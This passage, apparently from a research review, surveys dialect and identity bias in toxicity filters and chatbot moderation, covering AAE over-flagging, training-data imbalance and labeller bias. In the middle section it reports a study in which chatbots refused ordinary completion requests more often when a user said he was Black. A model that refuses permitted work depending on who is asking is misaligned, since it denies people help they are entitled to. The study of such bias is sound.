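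Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2024), in *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, had three small language models rate the toxicity of statements in 60 language varieties. They subtracted the average difference in accuracy between a standard language and its dialects, about 4 percentage points, from 100% to get a consistency score of 96%. Agreement with human ratings was a much bigger problem, at only 49%. The consistency score can also hide errors, because a model that wrongly flagged ten harmless statements in dialect and wrongly cleared ten harmful ones in the standard language would be equally accurate in both.

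Higher toxicity scores for a dialect don't always lead to more blocking. *How AI Fails* (2025), a teaching demonstration, shows that a toxicity model had a higher false positive rate for African American English (AAE) than for standard English at nearly every threshold. But the median AAE post scored only about 0.05, so most AAE posts would pass at the thresholds websites normally use.

Chatbots can react differently to a user's dialect and to the user's stated identity. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked two open models to complete sentences about gender, race, religion and politics. The models refused more often when the user said he was Black, but almost never when the instruction was in AAE or Singaporean English. The answers to the dialect prompts were also more negative. Haq and Saldías tested the models' own refusals rather than separate filters, and used only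 one short instruction for each dialect. Starting an instruction with "Yo" may have made the request seem casual, regardless of what the models associated with the dialect.

### Which of the old causes remain

The bias against "gay" and "Muslim" in commercial services closely resembles the problem that Dixon and colleagues traced to unbalanced training data. In HateXplain, one of the datasets that Hartmann and colleagues used, 85% of the sentences with a neutral word for a tested group were labeled as hate, so a classifier trained on it would probably have the same bias. The companies have not published enough about their training data to confirm that unbalanced data is the cause.

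The cause of dialect bias is less certain. In 2019 the best evidence pointed to labellers who misunderstood AAE. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of the field, cites later work by Sap and colleagues, which found that labellers with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language that way. None of the newer audits examined the labels behind a commercial filter. Kim and colleagues produced the same kind of over-flagging with consistent labels, just by leaving dialects out of the training data. Over-flagging of AAE today therefore does not prove that the labels were biased, because it can also come from a shortage of harmless examples, as the bias against identity terms did.

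Neither explanation fits the models' failure to detect hatred of women, which depended on how they interpreted the same sentence about different groups. OpenAI's endpoint missed harmful prompts written in dialect partly because the text was unfamiliar.

The right fix depends on whether a filter flags too many harmless prompts or misses too many harmful ones. Raising NSFW-T's threshold would stop it from flagging some harmless AAE prompts, but the same change to OpenAI's endpoint would make it miss even more of the harmful ones. Adding well-labelled dialect examples might reduce both errors, though Kim and colleagues' training experiment showed a benefit only for false positives.
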